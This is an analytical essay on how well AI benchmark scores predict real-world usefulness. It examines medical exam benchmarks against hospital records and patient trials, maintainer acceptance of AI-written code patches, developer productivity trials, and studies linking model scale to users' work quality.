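A vote records which of two answers someone preferred after reading both. It can reflect whether the answer was correct only if the voter knew enough to tell, and it doesn't record whether the voter later did anything useful with the answer. A model can win a vote with a wrong answer if the other answer is worse, and a confident tone or neat layout may also sway the voter. The questions come from visitors to one website, and may differ greatly from what a law firm or a school would ask.

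The correlation of 0.96 also depends on which models are compared, because a high correlation is easier to get when the models vary widely in quality. A benchmark that matches the votes may not predict everything the votes predict. If votes correlated 0.60 with how often a model's advice solves a customer's problem, a benchmark that correlates 0.96 with the votes could correlate anywhere from 0.35 to 0.80 with that outcome.

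## Whether scores stand in for real-world ability

A few studies in medicine and software use criteria further removed from testing than Chatbot Arena's votes, such as what a doctor wrote in a patient's record, whether a software project would accept a piece of code, or how long a job took.

### A lower level and a different order

A benchmark can rank models correctly even when they do much worse in real use than on the test. Similarly, scores fell in the ImageNet rebuild but the order held. If programmers accept each model's work at a rate 30 percentage points below its score on a coding benchmark, a buyer who picks the top scorer still gets the most useful model.

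Now suppose four models score 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and programmers accept 80%, 50%, 70% and 60% of their work, respectively. Scores and acceptance rates both average 65%, but their rank correlation is −0.4, and the model with the highest score has only the third-highest acceptance rate.

Psychologists call the correlation between a test and its criterion a validity coefficient. Estimating one requires many models, each measured in use, but a single model can reveal a gap between benchmark scores and performance in use. Perrett and colleagues point out that ChatGPT 5.2 matched or beat professionals on 74.9% of the tasks in GDPval, yet every program that the related Codex model wrote for their statistics competition fell short of the best human entries. This is a reason to doubt that the model works at expert level, but it doesn't show whether GDPval ranks models correctly.

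### Exam questions and hospital records

MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. It is the most common benchmark in the 100 most cited papers on medical language models, according to Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. They compared MedQA with records from a large academic medical centre. They classified the correct answer to each question as a drug or a diagnosis, then found ten notes in which a doctor had written that drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan. The criterion was how often a model reached the same decision as the doctor.

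| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Hospital cases matched to questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

All seven models did worse on the hospital cases than on MedQA, probably in part because MedQA offers answer options and a doctor's notes don't. The notes also contain far more medical detail, much of it irrelevant to the decision.

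The order of the models changed too. Llama 3 came sixth on MedQA and first on the hospital cases. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the two sets of scores as modest, but the rank correlation for the figures in the table is −0.04. With only seven models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.75. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital cases, which may have little to do with its medical knowledge. Without GPT-4, the rank correlation is 0.12.

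Alaa and colleagues also conclude that a right answer on MedQA hardly predicts success on the matching hospital cases, because the last column is only a little higher than the one before it. That comparison hides part of the effect, since the overall figure already includes the cases in the last column. If $m$ is a model's MedQA accuracy, $\alpha$ its accuracy on cases matched to questions it got right, and $\beta$ its accuracy on the other cases, then its overall accuracy on hospital cases is

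$$m\alpha + (1-m)\beta$$

For JSL MedLlama, $0.37 = 0.61 \times 0.49 + 0.39\beta$, so $\beta$, its accuracy after a wrong MedQA answer, is about 0.18. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy was about 45% after a right MedQA answer and 23% after a wrong one. So MedQA results helped predict which cases a model would get right, perhaps partly because common conditions are easier in both settings, but they did not help predict which model would do best.

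Doctors' decisions are an imperfect criterion because they can be wrong, and because a model that reproduces them has still only passed a test and has not treated patients. The accuracy figures are also a poor guide to current models, since the leading general models in the comparison, GPT-4 and Llama 3, date from 2023 and 2024.

### Members of the public with a language model

Patients don't give a model a complete description of their case. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial to find out how much this matters. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK read one or two of ten medical scenarios written by three doctors. For each scenario, they chose a course of action on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that led to their choice.

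Three groups had to consult a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever its members would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
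| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who were given a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

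The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The models also made mistakes. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

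Participants also left some of the models' correct suggestions out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Bean and colleagues then asked whether simpler tests would have predicted these results. Using 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios, they compared each model's accuracy on a topic with its users' results on the matching scenario. Across the 30 combinations of model and scenario, model accuracy and user results were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

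They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients did better than real ones, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right course of action either in all ten attempts or in none. On a scenario where simulated GPT-4o users scored 10 points higher, real users scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and real users' scores showed no relationship.

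These correlations are mostly across scenarios, so they show that MedQA scores and simulated patients poorly predict which medical problems people will handle well. They can't show whether MedQA ranks models by usefulness to patients, because the trial had only three models and their users got similar results. Some MedQA scores are also noisy. Only six questions were about tinnitus, so a model with a true accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 16 percentage points on that topic.

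All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users will benefit. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) has a more encouraging result for simulations. In a randomised, double-blind examination with psychiatrists playing patients, an agent trained with simulated patients did better than the model it was built from. It also did better in an automated evaluation on 127 scenarios. However, the study compares only two models, and a psychiatrist who plays a patient knows which symptoms matter.

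### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

In software, the equivalent of the doctor's decision is a maintainer's decision about whether a change should go into an open-source project. Maintainers consider style and side effects as well as whether the code works. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what wrote them. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

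Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so they also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After adjusting for maintainers' inconsistency, their acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR estimates that, even with the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some rejected patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

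METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. This could exaggerate the gap because, as OpenAI found, correct repairs can fail tests written for a different repair. METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 issues, and only one issue had a valid patch among them. With so small a sample, the true share of such issues could plausibly be as high as about 19%.

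The study is good evidence that test scores differ in level from maintainers' acceptance rates, but weak evidence about whether the two rank models the same way. The five models passed the tests on 30, 51, 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 issues. GPT-5, which passed on 61, wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models that passed on 60 and 63, which suggests that the tests may not rank closely matched models as maintainers would. But five models, four of them from one company, are too few to estimate a correlation. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level and shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

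METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems.

### Developers with and without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR between February and June 2025 to measure whether AI tools help programmers get more done, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers chose at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. At the time, the best models could solve 40–52% of the issues in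 SWE-bench Verified.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and economists and machine-learning experts expected cuts of almost 40%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which suggests that people's own estimates are an unreliable criterion.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

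| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten developers from the original | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks AI probably sped up developers by early 2026, but considers its new figures an unreliable guide to how much. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

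*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates the effect of the missing tasks and developers. Its estimated speedup of about 20% rests on assumptions chosen to favour AI and is not meant as a best guess.

### What a trial of assistance measures

Both the medical trial and the developer trials measure a person and a tool together. If the two do poorly together, the benchmark score may still accurately measure what the model can do alone. In the medical trial, a model that names the right condition 95% of the time from a full description does have that ability. The score is misleading only if someone uses it to predict how well patients will do. Similarly, SWE-bench Verified doesn't test whether a developer who knows a project well would save time by explaining a task to a model and checking its work.

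The size of the benefit also depends on how good people are without help. In a trial with translators (Merali, 2024, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*), a tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model cut time per task by 21.1% for slower translators and 4.9% for faster ones. The same improvement in a model can therefore look large or small depending on whom researchers recruit.

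People using a model can also do better than the model does alone. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people answered questions with the help of assistants that search documents. With each of three models, they were more accurate than the assistant alone. They did better with a model of 8 billion parameters than with one of 3 billion, but a further increase to 70 billion made no significant difference.

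### Studies of many models in use

Several studies come close to what a validity coefficient requires.

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 243 programmers, mostly students, solve short coding tasks with one of seven models or with no model. They chose models whose scores on benchmarks such as HumanEval differed. Programmers without a model took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table combines autocomplete and chat versions of the same model.

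| Model, from lowest to highest benchmark performance | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds |
| GPT-4o | −60 seconds |

The least useful model also had the lowest benchmark scores. Above that level, higher scores brought little further benefit. The chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher on HumanEval than the chat version of CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, with an interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. Each of the seven versions had only about 25 to 35 users, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the better models.

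Mozannar and colleagues also found that programmers' choices were a poor guide to the time they saved. Programmers accepted 9% of suggestions from CodeLlama-7b, which didn't help them, and only 5% from CodeLlama-34b, which apparently did. *Copilot Arena* (2025) also relies on programmers' choices, ranking about ten coding models by which suggestions developers choose during their own work. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.1 or less with most of the fixed benchmarks it was compared with, and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding votes. As a validity coefficient, 0.1 is very low. But with so few models, the confidence interval around it runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, and the criterion, developers' choices, may not reflect how much work gets done.

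The economist Ali Merali ran two experiments with more models. In one, 300 professional translators used one of 13 models or none. For every tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Models trained with more computation also generally score higher on benchmarks, so this is indirect evidence that scores can rank models by usefulness.

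In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) repeated the design with 13 more models and over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. For written and analytical tasks, Merali also had expert graders mark answers that the models produced alone. This comes closest to the study needed, because it compares the models' own performance with their users' performance on the same tasks.

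| | Model alone | Person with the model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 3.5 |
| Weaker models | 3.3–3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5.0–6.0 | about 4.3 |

The models' own grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in computation, while the grades of people using them didn't rise. A manager who chose a model by the quality of its own answers would therefore not have improved the quality of assisted work, though the choice would have been sensible for work that nobody edits. Newer models also saved more time, about 8% for each year of progress, so whether a score is valid depends on which outcome the manager cares about.

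Noise probably doesn't explain the flat line. With roughly 36 people per model, an average grade has a standard error of about 0.3 points, and the models' own grades differed by more than 2 points. Merali thinks people edited the best models' answers down towards their own level. Or they may have told the model less about the task than Merali did, as often happened in the medical trial. The tasks took less than an hour and the chat interface offered few tools, so the result may not apply to today's agents.

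Even these experiments don't report a correlation between scores on a standard benchmark and usefulness. Merali relates outcomes to computation and release date, and models working alone were graded on the experiment's own tasks.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) starts from benchmark scores and follows developers who switched to newer models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. It compares the share of their proposed code changes that were merged in the seven days before and after each release. Higher scores on coding benchmarks were not accompanied by a higher merge rate. The older models may already have been good enough for the developers' tasks, in which case a harder benchmark could rank the models correctly and still be irrelevant to this work. The merge rate is also a rough measure of productivity, because developers merged almost all of the changes themselves,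 and someone who used a better model to attempt harder tasks might have the same merge rate as before.

### The case for measuring usefulness directly

If scores are such an uncertain guide, researchers could measure usefulness itself. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue for this on the basis of 28 cases in education, healthcare, software and law. They describe three recurring faults. Developers rely on convenient measures that nobody has validated, they test people only while the AI is helping them, and they report averages that hide failures for particular groups. The paper defines the usefulness of a system to a person with a particular goal as

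$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

where $C$ is a list of measurements, such as the quality of decisions or how much the person remembers later. To apply this, an evaluator would identify who is affected and what they want, choose measurements for each goal, work out how the system might change people's behaviour, and then follow them over time.

The argument is most convincing for effects that no test of a model could reveal. For example, a student programmer may finish exercises faster with AI but learn less from them, and a researcher can find this out only by testing the student later without the AI.

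The 28 cases are weaker evidence that benchmarks in general fail. Mondal and Bhardwaj selected documented problems, so the cases can't show how often high scores lead to useful systems. Several don't involve generative AI, including a hospital prediction system that missed 67% of sepsis cases despite good results in its developer's validation. That failure shows that a convenient measure can mislead, but measures of usefulness can mislead too.

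The formula also leaves the baseline open, and the choice can change the answer. The baseline may be what the person could do before using the AI, or what they would have been able to do by the later date without it. Suppose a junior engineer's score on a debugging test would rise from 50 to 60 in six months of ordinary work, but rises to 65 with an AI tool. Comparing with the starting score credits the tool with 15 points, although it added only 5. To estimate the 5, a researcher needs a similar group without the tool, and METR's second trial shows how hard it has become to recruit one.

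Companies' own records are cheaper than trials but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) uses this figure to estimate that coding agents more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with it. Becker and colleagues had warned that AI can lead developers to write longer code or split a job into more pieces without getting more done. The study of model upgrades used a different measure of merged code and found no gain, so the choice of measure can affect estimates of usefulness as much as it affects benchmark results.

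Trials are also slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time newer models had replaced all three in the study. In the original developer trial, 246 tasks of about two hours each at $150 an hour cost roughly $74,000 in pay alone. The trial produced one comparison, with an interval 37 points wide. Halving that width would take about four times as many tasks and cost nearly $300,000. Doing this for each of 20 models would cost about $6 million.

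Mondal and Bhardwaj suggest cheaper instruments, including simulated users. The medical trial is a reason to check simulated users against real people before relying on them.

Alaa and colleagues would keep benchmarks, since anyone can run one and most researchers can't install a model in a hospital, but would validate them against practice. They propose that hospitals compare public benchmarks with their own records and publish how well each one predicts clinical performance, without releasing any patient data. Developers could then use the benchmarks that hospitals found most informative. Hospitals would validate each benchmark once instead of validating every model, although they would have to repeat the work as models changed. A hospital could use such a benchmark to narrow twenty models down to two or three, but would still need a trial with its own patients to find out whether any of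 them is good enough.
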